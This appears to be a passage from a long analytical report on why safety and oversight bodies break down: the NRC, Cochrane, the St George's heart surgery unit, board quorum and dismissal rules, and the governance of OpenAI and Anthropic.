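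The NRC's majority could not get rid of Jaczko, but they didn't need to, because they could outvote him and the staff carried out their decisions. Almost the opposite happened at OpenAI, where the directors could dismiss Sam Altman in minutes but couldn't make the dismissal last. The law protected the NRC because it gave each commissioner an equal vote and a right to information, and because the commission had a well-funded agency to act on its votes. The Chemical Safety Board also had a legal foundation, but it often lacked the members and investigators to do much with it.

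Legal protection also depends on whether the president respects it. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no reason. Commissioners who can lose their seats over an unwelcome vote are less independent than Jaczko's colleagues were, even if the rest of the law stays the same.

By the start of 2026, the Chemical Safety Board no longer had a backlog and its members had stopped fighting in public, but the White House had proposed to end its funding and close it by the end of September. Congress had rejected similar proposals during Trump's first term.

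## Whether feuds in scientific and medical bodies do harm and can be repaired

At both American agencies, the worst of the fighting ended when someone left. Scientists and doctors who fall out may face years of working together, so it matters more to them whether broken trust can be repaired. Two of their feuds left detailed records. Cochrane, a charity whose members review medical evidence, expelled one of its founders. St George's Hospital in London tried mediation, exclusion, outside reviews and a new leader to settle a feud among its heart surgeons. Surgeons in a unit like this meet regularly to judge which deaths they could have prevented, so the case is relevant even though the unit isn't a safety body. Hospitals also count deaths, so people have tried to measure whether this feud did harm.

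### Cochrane expels a founding member

Peter Gøtzsche, a Danish physician, helped found Cochrane and directed its Nordic center. *Statement of Cochrane Work Review Group Editorial Base on recent developments* (Verbeek, 2018) reports that he won a seat on Cochrane's governing board in 2017 with more votes than any other candidate. Cochrane allowed a minority of each review's authors to have drug company money, but he wanted it to allow none.

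On September 13, 2018, the other 12 members of Cochrane's board voted on whether to expel Gøtzsche. Six were in favor, five were against and one abstained. Four of the five opponents resigned. Cochrane's rules required a balance between elected and appointed members, so two appointed members then had to step down as well. That left six of the original 13 members, not counting Gøtzsche, and on September 25 they voted unanimously to make the expulsion final.

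The board was less divided about his conduct than about expelling him. At the same meeting, 11 members voted that he had breached the trustees' code of conduct and nobody voted that he hadn't (Cochrane, 2018), so at least four of the five people who opposed the expulsion must have thought he had broken the rules. In their resignation letter, Gartlehner, Hammerstein and colleagues (2018) called the penalty "disproportionate" and objected to expelling "inconvenient members".

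The four resigned because they could not in good conscience defend the board's decision in public, as board members have to do. But the vote on September 13 only gave Gøtzsche notice, and he could still respond before the final decision. By leaving, they gave up their chance to change the result of the second vote, which could have been a 6–6 tie if they had stayed and the member who abstained had joined them.

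In written answers to its members, Cochrane (2018) gave examples of what it called years of disruptive behavior by Gøtzsche. In a 2015 letter to the British Medical Journal, he suggested that Cochrane's editors might be protecting psychiatrists or the drug industry, and he later apologized. In early 2018 two physicians complained about documents he had written on Cochrane letterhead, including expert evidence for a criminal trial. The board said it had warned him many times and that his scientific opinions had nothing to do with its decision.

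Gøtzsche said Cochrane's leaders were suppressing dissent. That summer he and two colleagues had published a harsh criticism of Cochrane's review of HPV vaccines, claiming it had missed nearly half of the eligible trials. Cochrane answered that it had missed only a few, and that adding them made little or no difference to the main results. Jos Verbeek, who edited one of Cochrane's review groups, thought this dispute seemed to have played a role in the conflict. In *Cochrane Admitted Guilt for Defamation*, a partisan essay published by Brownstone, Gøtzsche writes that he was the victim of the bullying and that the chief executive made the board choose between the two of them.

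The board had asked an independent lawyer to look into accusations by and against Gøtzsche. According to the board, the lawyer concluded that a senior manager and others whom Gøtzsche had accused had done nothing wrong. Gøtzsche says the lawyer's report did not identify the bad behavior for which the board expelled him. Both statements could be true, because clearing the people he accused doesn't prove anything against him. The board cited privacy and refused to release more, so ordinary members knew the outcome but could not judge the evidence, much like people who read OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review.

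### How Cochrane recovered

Verbeek thought that early mediation could have limited the damage, and that the six remaining board members should have resigned to allow a fresh start. In response to similar suggestions, the board said it had exhausted its other options. It held three online meetings in October, which at least 175 people attended, and promised clearer policies on behavior and on who may speak for Cochrane.

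Many members still had doubts. In November the Cochrane Council's *Report to the Governing Board* passed on complaints that the process had not been transparent and that Cochrane now seemed intolerant of criticism. A few people wanted Gøtzsche back. More than 1,200 people then voted to fill four board seats, according to Cochrane's *Governing Board elections December 2018* (2018). One of the winners, Karsten Juhl Jørgensen, had worked with Gøtzsche for years at the Nordic center, so the expulsion had not shut out everyone close to him. By the following April, the board had a working group on procedures for resolving disputes.

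Joerg Meerpohl, one of the four who resigned, became a trustee again in November 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees The Cochrane Collaboration*. He had once been unable to defend the board's decisions, but six years later he was willing to share responsibility for them.

The crisis was embarrassing, but it did not disable the board, which could still vote, hold an election and change its policies. Cochrane's reviewers work in separate groups around the world and don't need the board's approval for each review. The clearest harm was that the board made its final decision about Gøtzsche without the members most likely to disagree.

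### Two camps at St George's

The feud at St George's had gone on for years before it became famous. In 2010 an outside reviewer, John Wallwork, described a breakdown in relationships among the heart surgery staff, and another review in 2014 reached similar conclusions. The hospital did not carry out many of Wallwork's recommendations, perhaps because no one was in charge for long enough to do so. It had six chief executives after 2010, four of them temporary. This history comes from the Independent Scrutiny Panel's *Report to NHS England and NHS Improvement and St George’s University Hospitals* (2020).

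In May 2017 the body that monitors heart surgery in Britain warned the hospital that too many of its patients were dying. It sends these alerts when a unit's survival rate is at least two standard deviations worse than the national average. That December the hospital held a two-day event with professional mediators. It received a second alert in April 2018 and asked for an outside review.

For *Independent Review of Cardiac Surgery Service*, health consultant Mike Bewick and Simon Haynes, a heart anesthetist from Newcastle, spent three weeks that summer examining the unit. They interviewed 39 staff in confidence, including all six surgeons, analyzed four years of results, and sat in on a meeting where the unit reviewed its deaths. Many staff described two camps of three surgeons each, and some spoke of a "toxic atmosphere" and a "dark force".

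Everyone interviewed agreed that relationships had improved after the mediation. There was less shouting, but most thought the surgeons were merely on their best behavior and that the improvement had not lasted. National inspectors who visited soon afterwards also concluded that the mediation had worked only briefly, according to the BBC's *St George's Hospital*.

Two days of mediation may persuade surgeons to stop insulting each other, but these surgeons still had a reason to compete for referrals. Heart specialists referred patients to a particular surgeon, not to a shared waiting list, so some surgeons performed twice as many operations as the national average while others had far fewer. Wallwork had also warned about the influence of private practice.

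Then, in August 2018, the hospital took the harsher step of excluding two surgeons from work. One of them, Marjan Jahangiri, challenged her exclusion in the High Court, which ruled it unlawful, National Health Executive reported. Both surgeons returned. At the end of August all 20 of the hospital's cardiologists told managers that heart surgery there had become unsafe, and within days the health authorities restricted the unit to low-risk operations. In December a new clinical lead arrived from outside.

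### Why the death rates differ

Published death rates for the unit range from 1.7% to 3.9%. The figures in the first and last rows of the table come from the hospital's reply to a coroner, *Response from St Georges University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2022).

| Period | St George's | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 to March 2016 | 3.2%, adjusted for risk | 1.7% predicted | St George's University Hospitals |
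| 2014 to 2017 | 3.7% | 2.0% in the UK, 2013–16 | Bewick and Haynes |
| April 2015 to March 2018 | 3.4% | 2.7% in the UK, 2017–18 | Independent Scrutiny Panel |
| December 2018 to July 2019 | 1.7% | 2.7% in the UK, 2017–18 | Independent Scrutiny Panel |
| November 2021 to May 2022 | 3.9% | None given | St George's University Hospitals |

The figures cover different years, and only the first row allows for how ill the patients were. The national averages also differ. St George's was 1.7 percentage points above average in Bewick and Haynes's comparison but only 0.7 points above in the panel's, mostly because the panel used a higher average.

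Several surgeons told Bewick and Haynes that their patients were unusually ill because the hospital had been sending easier cases elsewhere to shorten its waiting list. The reviewers doubted that this explained the deaths, since average predicted risk varied little between British units. The local coroner, Fiona Wilcox, sided with the surgeons and concluded in *Regulation 28* (2022) that the unit should never have received an alert. She said there had been only about 11 more deaths than expected, most of them in 2014, a year that counted towards both alerts.

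Her account is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Taken at face value, the hospital's numbers for 2013 to 2016 imply about 38 more deaths than predicted among 2,505 operations. Bewick and Haynes also saw signs of excess deaths between roughly the 600th and 2,800th operations after January 2014, which at the unit's usual pace was from about autumn 2014 to mid-2017. So the death rate was probably too high for a few years, though by less than the most alarming comparison suggests.

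### Whether the new lead halved the death rate

The panel reported that 1.7% of patients died in the seven months after the new lead arrived, compared with 3.4% between 2015 and 2018. It listed the lower death rate among the unit's improvements and praised the lead's contribution. Readers might naturally conclude that better leadership had ended the feud and saved lives.

But the mix of patients had changed. In September 2018 the authorities limited the unit's surgeons to operations with a predicted risk of death of 2% or less, and in December they raised the limit to 5%. Only the new lead could take riskier cases. The hospital also stopped sending low-risk patients to private hospitals. It therefore treated fewer of the riskiest cases and more low-risk ones, which would lower the death rate even if the surgery was no better.

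The hospital's later figures show how much this could matter. In the six months from November 2021, when the other surgeons were returning to complex work, 10 of 255 patients died. Eight of those deaths were among the 54 patients whom the old limits would have covered. Only two of the other 201 patients died, or 1%. When the limits ended in April 2021, high-risk patients had made up about 8% of planned operations, but in these six months they were 21% of all operations. If we keep both groups' death rates the same and reduce the high-risk share from 21% to 8%, the overall rate falls from 3.9% to 2.1%. So a change in patients alone can nearly halve it. (The 3.9% is not evidence that care had become worse, since risk scores predicted about five deaths in the high-risk group and eight could easily be bad luck.)

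Seven months is also a short time. The panel does not give the number of operations, but suppose there were 400 and seven patients died. If the true death rate were still 3.4%, there would be seven or fewer deaths only about 4% of the time, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. If the rate had already fallen to the national average of 2.7%, there would be seven or fewer deaths about 16% of the time.

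It had probably fallen somewhat by then, partly because of regression to the mean. A unit that attracts attention after an unusually bad run will usually do better next time, whatever anyone does. With 31 units and an alert threshold of two standard deviations, bad luck alone would trigger at least one alert about half the time. St George's was back within the expected range for the three years to March 2018, which ended eight months before the new lead started.

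Many other things changed in 2018 and 2019. The hospital started using new protocols, reviewed deaths more carefully and planned to share patients out among the surgeons. Some of this was the new lead's work, and it may well have helped, but the drop from 3.4% to 1.7% is very weak evidence of how much.

Similarly, the feud by itself can't explain the deaths, because it existed before, during and after the period of poor results. The surgeons were already at odds in 2010, but the first alert concerned operations from 2013 onwards, and Bewick and Haynes wrote that the service had flourished until recently. The results then returned to the expected range while the two camps still existed.

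The feud could have made something else worse, though. Most of the excess deaths followed complex operations, while results for simple bypass and valve operations were generally acceptable. This fits with the feud having done harm, because complex patients need more cooperation between surgeons, anesthetists and intensive care doctors. But complex operations also demand more skill, and their results depend more on how ill the patients were.

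### Sixty-seven deaths and one coroner

A larger review, NHS Improvement's *Independent Mortality Review of Cardiac Surgery at St George's University Hospitals* (2020), examined whether poor care had caused any of 202 deaths between April 2013 and December 2018. Twelve specialists from other hospitals read the records in 29 sessions and scored the care before, during and after each operation. They concluded that problems in care had at least probably contributed to 67 of the deaths.

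The reviewers only occasionally blamed poor relationships. In one case, surgeons and intensive care doctors had argued in the patient's notes, using block capitals and many exclamation marks, and the patient died six days after surgery. The reviewers were more troubled by how the unit had examined its own deaths. They compared 54 of their scores with the unit's, and half differed by more than one point on a six-point scale, with the unit generally scoring itself more leniently. One surgeon had helped to review the death of a patient he or she had operated on, which looks more like the result of too much trust than of a feud.

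Critics contrasted the 67 deaths with the much smaller number in the original alert, although the two figures measure different things. An MP put the alert's number at 11 or 12 in a Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *St George's University Hospitals Trust* (2022). Even an excellent hospital would have some deaths to which mistakes contributed, and the reviewers had no similar set of deaths from another hospital to compare. They also knew that every patient had died, which they admitted may have made them more critical.

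Wilcox had to examine the 67 cases as coroner. By May 2022 she had held around 30 inquests and had agreed with the review's criticisms in only one. She pointed out that the reviewers relied on the hospital's often incomplete records, took no evidence from most of the staff involved, and spent as little as 10 to 20 minutes on simple cases. NHS England (2022) replied that surgeons and cardiologists had seen the drafts and sent comments, which the panel had spent days considering. It also argued that an inquest has a different purpose, and that a coroner's disagreement doesn't make the experts' opinions worthless.

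Some disagreement is normal, but this much is hard to explain. The reviewers estimated a more than 50% chance that poor care contributed to the death in each case. If they were right, at least 15 of the 30 inquests should have reached the same conclusion. Wilcox may have applied a stricter test, and she heard from doctors who had reputations to protect. Even so, the review probably overstated the number of deaths that better care would have prevented.

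However, her findings don't prove that the death rate was normal. If 30 seriously ill patients die at a hospital where 20 deaths would be usual, a coroner could reasonably find a natural cause for each death, even though 10 of the patients would have survived at another hospital. An inquest can show whether a particular doctor made a mistake, but it is a poor way to detect slightly worse care across hundreds of patients.

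The review also created new distrust. The hospital referred its surgeons to the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors. In Jahangiri's case, the council found nothing to investigate, and Wilcox praised her care. Jahangiri brought a legal claim against the hospital. St George's University Hospitals' *Joint public statement regarding Professor Marjan Jahangiri, Consultant Cardiac Surgeon* later acknowledged her distress. NHS England worried that Wilcox's criticism would discourage experts from joining future reviews.

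### Experiments on repairing trust

Psychologists have tested some ways of repairing trust under much simpler conditions. In the 2004 paper *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin, Cecily Cooper and Kurt Dirks had people watch a recorded job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier job. Some viewers heard that the accountant had not known the rules, and others heard that the mistake was deliberate. The accountant then either apologized or denied responsibility.

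Viewers trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial when the accusation was about competence, but the reverse was true when it was about integrity. The usual explanation is that people think a person can learn from a mistake, but take a single dishonest act as a sign of bad character, so admitting to it does more harm than the apology can undo. In a second experiment, where evidence of guilt or innocence came out later, an apology worked better for the guilty and a denial worked better for the innocent.

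When the mortality review came out in March 2020, St George's apologized unreservedly to families. The review was mostly about the quality of care, and the first experiment supports apologizing in such cases. But the second experiment suggests that an apology can do harm if later evidence points to innocence, as many of the inquests did. The hospital was also in effect apologizing for its surgeons, some of whom did not accept that they had done anything wrong, and Kim and his colleagues did not test apologies made on someone else's behalf.

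At Cochrane, each side accused the other of something close to dishonesty, and each denied it. The experiment suggests that both denials would have reassured onlookers, but the accountant in it had no opponent. In a feud, believing one side's denial often means deciding that the other side is lying, so denials that help each person separately can leave the group more divided.

These experiments measured whether people trusted the accountant, not whether he deserved their trust. A dishonest executive who had read them would know to deny the accusation. A safety committee that has caught someone in a lie should therefore care more about whether it can check what he does next than about how convincing his answer sounds.

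Some evidence suggests that conduct does more than words to repair trust. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people play a money game over several rounds with a partner who began by behaving selfishly. Trust recovered once the partner had behaved well for several rounds, and a promise to change made the recovery faster. But if the partner had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and a run of good behavior.

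The result may help to explain why the mediation at St George's faded, although it comes from strangers playing for small sums, not surgeons with a decade of grievances. The surgeons could promise to work together, but while each kept their own referrals, they had few chances to show that they meant it. The Scrutiny Panel later recommended that a team of specialists decide who operates on each patient, whichever surgeon the referral names. That system would make it easy to spot a surgeon who hoarded patients, and would let one who shared them gradually build a record of cooperation.

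Bewick and Haynes had called the surgical team "incompatible" and wanted to restructure it urgently. Yet all six surgeons from 2017 still worked there in August 2022, with the outside lead as a seventh. That month the national training body began sending trainee surgeons back to the unit, almost four years after withdrawing them, and praised "significant improvements" in its culture.

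## Rules inside a body that reduce its dependence on trust

Safety bodies can adopt rules that work even when their members don't trust each other. For example, a member who no longer believes the chair can still get the test results if a rule requires someone to send them to her. Similarly, having a team of specialists decide who operated on each heart patient at St George's would work even if the surgeons couldn't stand each other.

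AI companies could adopt more of these rules. Stelling and colleagues scored the governance part of twelve companies' safety policies, and the median score was 20%. A company that combined the best published practice among the twelve on each point would have scored 75%.

### Getting the facts

Information rights help a body that would otherwise decide without the facts it needs. The law does little to make directors ask for those facts. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which covers both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company, fully protects directors who rely in good faith on an officer's report. Directors have to rely on such reports to run a company, but the protection gives them little reason to check a summary. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach read the minutes of 11 Israeli companies for *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013). The directors asked for more information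 on only 8% of the issues they discussed and disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5%.

A right to ask for information also helps little when members don't know what to ask. America's nuclear commissioners had that right and still didn't find out about their chairman's plan for Yucca Mountain. Automatic delivery is safer. Every member of Ruth's committee would get the full results when the chief executive does, along with a tester's phone number. Schuett and colleagues suggest that members of an AI ethics board could also sit in on project meetings and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. In 2024 OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.

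All this takes members' time and makes leaks more likely. It can also fail if the company hides a bad result in a very long document, or if the tester is too frightened to say anything useful on the phone. Schuett and colleagues warn that managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative. They expect internal auditors and outside reviewers to be the most objective, and advise boards to cross-check anything important.

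Writing claims down and checking them at their source addresses the same problem. Before a vote, the committee lists each claim that could change the result, who made it, and how that person knows. Someone then calls the original source, as Murati did when Altman told her that a model could skip its safety review. This might take an afternoon, and it would have caught some of the secondhand stories in Sutskever's memo. But people may say less when they have to write it down, a careful liar will choose words that are technically true, and the source can also lie.

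An independent chair, lawyer and secretariat make these checks easier to carry out. They also help a body that cannot decide, because a chair who is part of a quarrel can keep the other side's items off the agenda. A company's own lawyer usually reports to the chief executive, which creates a conflict of interest when the body is considering whether to dismiss the chief executive. Independent staff cost money, and Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding because a company can use funding to influence a board. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, has a budget of $20 million a year, and Meta pays the money into a trust several years ahead. Independent staff can still fail, because members have to trust a secretary who decides which papers they see.

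### How empty seats change a vote

A hypothetical safety board has nine seats and passes a motion when more than half of its sitting members vote for it. That takes five votes when the board has nine members, four when it has six, and three when it has four.

Suppose a faction of four members wants to loosen the release rules and the other five members oppose it. The table shows what happens as opponents leave and nobody replaces them. The last column adds a fixed quorum of five members, who must attend however many seats are empty.

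| Members sitting | Votes needed | If everyone votes | With a fixed quorum of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | Faction loses 4–5 | No change |
| 8 | 5 | Tie, 4–4 | No change |
| 7 | 4 | Faction wins 4–3 | Three opponents can block it by staying away |
| 6 | 4 | Faction wins 4–2 | Two opponents can block it by staying away |
| 5 | 3 | Faction wins 4–1 | One opponent can block it by staying away |
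| 4 | 3 | Faction wins 4–0 | No valid meeting |

The faction of four gains control if two of its five opponents leave, without anyone changing their mind. If two of the nine members leave at random, the chance that both are opponents is 5/9 × 4/8, or about 28%. A faction of three needs more of its opponents to leave. It would lose 3–6 on the full board, tie 3–3 if three opponents left, and win 3–2 if four did. With only four members left on the board, it would win 3–1.

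A fixed quorum protects the board from a takeover, but it can also leave the board unable to make decisions. That risk is probably worth taking when the motion is to loosen a safety rule, but not when the board needs to order an emergency halt.

By default, a quorum in Delaware is a majority of the entire board, even if there are vacancies, according to a 1922 ruling cited in *Why Does Determining A Quorum Have To Be So Complicated?* (2014). A five-seat board therefore still needs three directors after two resign. In the District of Columbia, by contrast, D.C. Code's *§ 29–306.24. Quorum and voting* bases the quorum on the number of directors in office if a company has neither fixed the size of its board nor prescribed a number.

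The details of a quorum rule can undo its protection. Once Delaware directors have a quorum, a majority of those present decides, so an opponent's absence can help a faction as much as a resignation. A company's bylaws can also lower the quorum to a third of the seats. On the nine-seat board, three people could then meet and two of them could carry a vote. The default quorum for a committee is weaker still, because it counts only the members then serving. If three members of a four-person safety committee resign, the last one can act alone until the board steps in.

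George Farley was the last director on a defense company's three-seat board when he granted himself 25 million shares and a salary of $150,000 a year. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, the judge, Laster (2020), held both actions invalid because one director could not make a quorum of two, though he left open whether the court might validate them later. Quorum rules also give directors a reason to cheat. In a case that reached the Delaware Supreme Court (2021), the trial court had struck down a board's decisions because one director had deceived another to get a quorum.

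### Filling seats and staggering terms

A fixed quorum does little good if the faction can fill the empty seats. In Delaware it often can, because Delaware Code's *§ 223. Vacancies and newly created directorships* (2012) lets a majority of the remaining directors choose new ones even when they are too few for a quorum. On the invented board, a faction of three of the four remaining directors could appoint five friends and control eight of the nine seats. A company can set a different rule in its bylaws or certificate of incorporation.

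A rule for filling empty seats should set a deadline and say who acts if the board misses it. For example, if a seat has been empty for 60 days, an outside body could fill it from a list that the full board approved earlier. This helps against both takeovers and ties. The drawbacks are a rushed choice and some loss of control over who joins. A deadline also doesn't ensure that anyone will agree to serve. Farley says he asked at least six people to join his board, and they all refused. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, when fewer than half of a Delaware company's seats are filled, holders of 10% of the votes can ask a court to order an election, but this doesn't help a foundation without stockholders.

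Staggered terms make it harder to replace the whole body at once. Delaware lets a company divide its directors into up to three classes, with one class up for election each year. On a board of nine, someone who controls the elections but has no allies on the board can replace three members in the first year and needs a second year to get a majority. By default, stockholders can remove directors on such a board early only for cause. Staggered terms help most when executives follow a body's orders only because they expect it to still be there next year. But staggered terms protect incompetent and spiteful members just as well, and they cannot stop anyone from resigning.

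### Ties, recusal and mediation

The usual way to break a tie is to give someone a casting vote, and Delaware law lets a company give a director more than one vote. With eight members sitting, a faction of four that includes the holder of the casting vote has control. An outsider in that role is less partial but knows less about the model.

A safety body may do better to decide in advance what happens in a tie. One workable rule is that the stricter option applies for 30 days, which keeps a new model off the market and takes a dangerous one off it. The rule that a tied motion fails is a poor one, because it also blocks a motion to withdraw a dangerous model. The stricter-option rule lets half the members delay everything, so the body needs a way to end the delay, such as an outside test whose result both sides agree in advance to accept.

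Recusal means that a member with a personal interest in a decision does not vote on it. It stops a decision from depending on someone's shares or friendships, and it makes people more willing to obey the result. Delaware's law on deals that benefit a director relies on the votes of the disinterested directors, even if they are fewer than a quorum. The drawback is that the body loses votes and often expertise, since the people who know most about AI tend to own shares in AI companies. Members can also misuse recusal to remove opposing votes. If a board is split 5–4, and the four persuade the chair that two of the five have a conflict, they win 4–3. The rules should therefore list the interests that count, and someone outside the dispute should apply them. The list should not include having already said that a model is dangerous.

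Early mediation is for a body that is about to stop making decisions because its members won't work together. Any two members could call in a mediator as soon as someone refuses to attend a meeting or answer a colleague. Votes would go ahead as usual so that nobody could use the mediation to stall. Mediation might cost a few thousand dollars and take several tense afternoons. It is poorly suited to resolving an accusation of lying, which depends more on evidence than goodwill, and its effects won't last if the members still have a reason to fight.

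### Removing a chief executive or a member

Boards improvise most when they dismiss someone, which is when mistakes are most expensive. A board could adopt a procedure like this one long before it expects to need it:

1. A member writes down each allegation with a date and the evidence for it. Someone who did not collect the allegations checks them at their source.
2. A lawyer who does not work for the chief executive advises on notice, quorum and votes, and on what major partners are free to do if he goes.
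3. The board, without the accused, opens an inquiry and hires an outside investigator, who has 14 days. The accused may not dismiss witnesses, destroy records or change the board's membership in the meantime.
4. The accused gets the allegations in writing and has five days to answer. Every voting member receives the whole answer.
5. The board finds a successor who has seen the evidence and will defend the decision in public. It also lists the ten people the company could least afford to lose and decides who will talk to each of them.
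6. The board meets, after a notice that states the purpose. It considers a reprimand and new reporting duties as well as dismissal.
7. If it dismisses the chief executive, it publishes an explanation that it drafted beforehand, with two or three documented incidents and his answer to them.

The timing of the announcement matters too. OpenAI's old board announced Altman's dismissal on a Friday afternoon. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, told Fortune (2023) that the timing gave employees no chance to have the deep conversations that might have reassured them.

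Delaware's courts do not require all these steps. A board can take up any subject at a regular meeting without warning, according to *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corp* (2014), a summary of a case about a dismissed chief executive. In April 2026 a court upheld the dismissal of Arthur T. Demoulas, head of the Market Basket grocery chain, although he had no advance notice (ArentFox Schiff, *No Advance Notice Required*).

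But the courts do object to trickery. In *Ghatty v. Mudili*, a 2025 case, three of a company's five directors planned to remove the other two as officers. The meeting agenda did not mention this, and even proposed "recognition and role expansion" for one of them. Walter (2025), in *Bait and Switch Board Meeting Notice Renders Officer Removals Improper*, writes that the notice complied with the bylaws, which required only three days' warning and no stated purpose. The court still let both officers keep their jobs because the notice was misleading, even though the three directors could have outvoted them.

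Skipping the meeting is risky too. Unless a company's own rules say otherwise, Delaware directors can act without a meeting only if all of them agree in writing. The law firm Reed Smith describes a case in which a founder backdated such an agreement and signed it "on behalf of" the two people he was removing, and the court threw it out.

Removing a fellow member should be harder than removing an executive, since a faction could use the power to get rid of its critics. Schuett and colleagues recommend requiring both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never allowing removal over a member's substantive decisions. The special majority should be a share of all seats, including vacant ones. If Cochrane had required two-thirds of its 13 seats, or nine votes, six members could not have expelled Gøtzsche before or after their opponents resigned.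 In an ordinary Delaware company, the stockholders remove directors. A court can too, but only with an earlier conviction or a finding of disloyalty, according to Thompson Hine's *Avoiding Tripwires*.

### Fairness against speed

A fair procedure makes a dismissal easier to defend, but it also gives the accused time to fight back, and Sam Altman's supporters needed only four days to get him reinstated as OpenAI's CEO.

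Suppose a sudden dismissal has a 40% chance of lasting, and a dismissal after an inquiry and an explanation has a 70% chance. If the accused has a 25% chance of derailing the inquiry, the slower route has about a 53% chance of success (0.75 × 70%), which is still better than sudden dismissal. The two routes are equally good when the chance of derailment is about 43%. These numbers are made up, but they suggest that a board should think hard about what the accused could do during a two-week inquiry. A chief executive with a loyal staff and a rich partner ready to hire them could probably do a great deal.

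The comparison also assumes that he deserves to be dismissed. If he doesn't, an inquiry that clears him is a success, and a sudden dismissal that is never reversed is unjust.

A board can get some of both advantages by suspending the chief executive quickly and dismissing him slowly. Paid leave during the inquiry takes away his control over staff and records without prejudging the result. It can still damage an innocent person's reputation, and a careless suspension may be illegal, as it was at St George's. The board also needs an exception for emergencies. If he is about to release a model that failed its tests, the directors should stop the release that day and hold the inquiry afterwards.

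### The evidence for these rules

Schuett and colleagues looked at public documents about a few existing or failed boards, including those at Meta, Microsoft, Google and Axon, and reasoned about what might have helped. They did not test whether any rule makes a board more effective, and they say that most choices depend so much on context that general advice is difficult to give. Axon's board is a reason for caution, because the company bypassed it even though the Policing Project had given it staff who did research and drafted its reports.

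David Yermack's 1996 study of 452 large American companies found that those with smaller boards had higher market values. This is weak evidence about safety, and the pattern may arise because struggling companies add directors. Schuett and colleagues think a board should grow with its workload, though they note that small boards agree more easily and that a conflict of interest does more harm in them. A small board also has fewer members to spare when seats fall empty.

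Experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, published in 2001, found that a person who really disagreed improved a group's thinking more than one playing devil's advocate. So a rule that appoints an official skeptic is a poor substitute for keeping a real dissenter like Daniel on the committee and attaching his objections to the minutes. The best evidence on regular board self-evaluation is the study of Dutch pension funds, where factions seemed to do less harm on boards that reviewed how they worked together. But boards that get along may also be more willing to review themselves.

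### Do rules show distrust?

A chief executive who has to put every claim in writing may conclude that the committee thinks he is a liar, and then tell it as little as the rules allow. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found a similar effect in an experiment reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player had 120 units of money and could give some to a partner, who received double the amount. The partner could first force the player to give at least 10. Players gave 23 units on average when their partners set no minimum and 17.5 when their partners set one.

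*Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2014) reviews the attempts to repeat this result. Several did not find that control left the partner worse off on average, though they generally found some people who gave less when controlled. Hagemann's study, one of these, had a gap of 5.3 units, almost as large as the original, but with only 30 players in each group, the study may have been too small to tell a real effect from luck.

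Kessler and Leider then ran their own version of the experiment, with a minimum of four units, to test whether it matters who imposes the restriction. In the first condition, the partner imposed it on the player. In the second, one person chose the restriction before either knew who would be the giver. In the third, both had to agree to it. The restriction backfired only in the first condition and worked best when both had agreed. Even in the first condition, it left the partner worse off only if the minimum was low and players would otherwise have been generous.

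This suggests that a safety body should adopt its rules while things are calm, before anyone knows who will be accused, and apply them to the chair as well as the chief executive. If Ruth demands written claims the week after a fight with Daniel, her demand looks much more like the version that backfired. Kessler and Leider cite research in which people accepted a ruling more readily when the authority was impartial and had let them speak. This is a reason to let an accused executive reply even if his answer is unlikely to change the vote.

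These were strangers playing for a few dollars a round, and giving away money is different from admitting that a test went badly. Still, a strict reporting rule may be worth some resentment. Suppose nine out of ten chief executives would volunteer 90% of their bad news, and the tenth only 10%. The rule annoys the nine, who now report 85%, but it forces the tenth up to 70%. The average rises only from 82% to 83.5%, but a safety committee exists mainly because of executives like the tenth, and it usually can't tell who they are.

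## Outside checks on a body that has stopped working

A safety committee can have excellent rules and still accomplish nothing, because its members may refuse to follow them or the chief executive may ignore its decisions. Then someone outside the committee has to act, such as a trust that can replace the directors, an outside reviewer or a regulator.

Outsiders can't do much unless they know that something is wrong, and they usually didn't see it happen. An outside check therefore depends heavily on who supplies its information and on who can ignore it, since a chief executive who has just ignored his own committee may ignore outsiders too.

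### Anthropic's trust after the listing

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it split control of ordinary votes from control of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and selling more stock to the public doesn't shrink that percentage. The general vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, though one of those seats requires additional approval, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

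The trust could therefore replace most of the board even if the founders objected. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If the directors had stopped overseeing the chief executive, the trustees would have to recruit new directors, elect them and wait for them to learn the job. That might fix a board that had been failing for months, but it would be a poor way to stop a release that was only days away.

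The prospectus listed one of the five trustee seats as vacant. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, since none of the four made his name in AI research. Trustees can notice that the chief executive is misleading the board without understanding a biology test, but it would help them to know which tester to call.

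So far, the trust's best-known use of its power has been choosing directors. By April 2026 it had filled all four of its seats, which gave it a majority on the board. One of those directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, leaving the vacancy that loops described in October. That left the trust's appointees as three of the six sitting directors. For more than four months the trust lacked the majority that is its main power, although it could have regained that majority by filling the seat. The trustees may simply have been searching carefully, but trustees who need months to fill a seat would struggle to act in an emergency.

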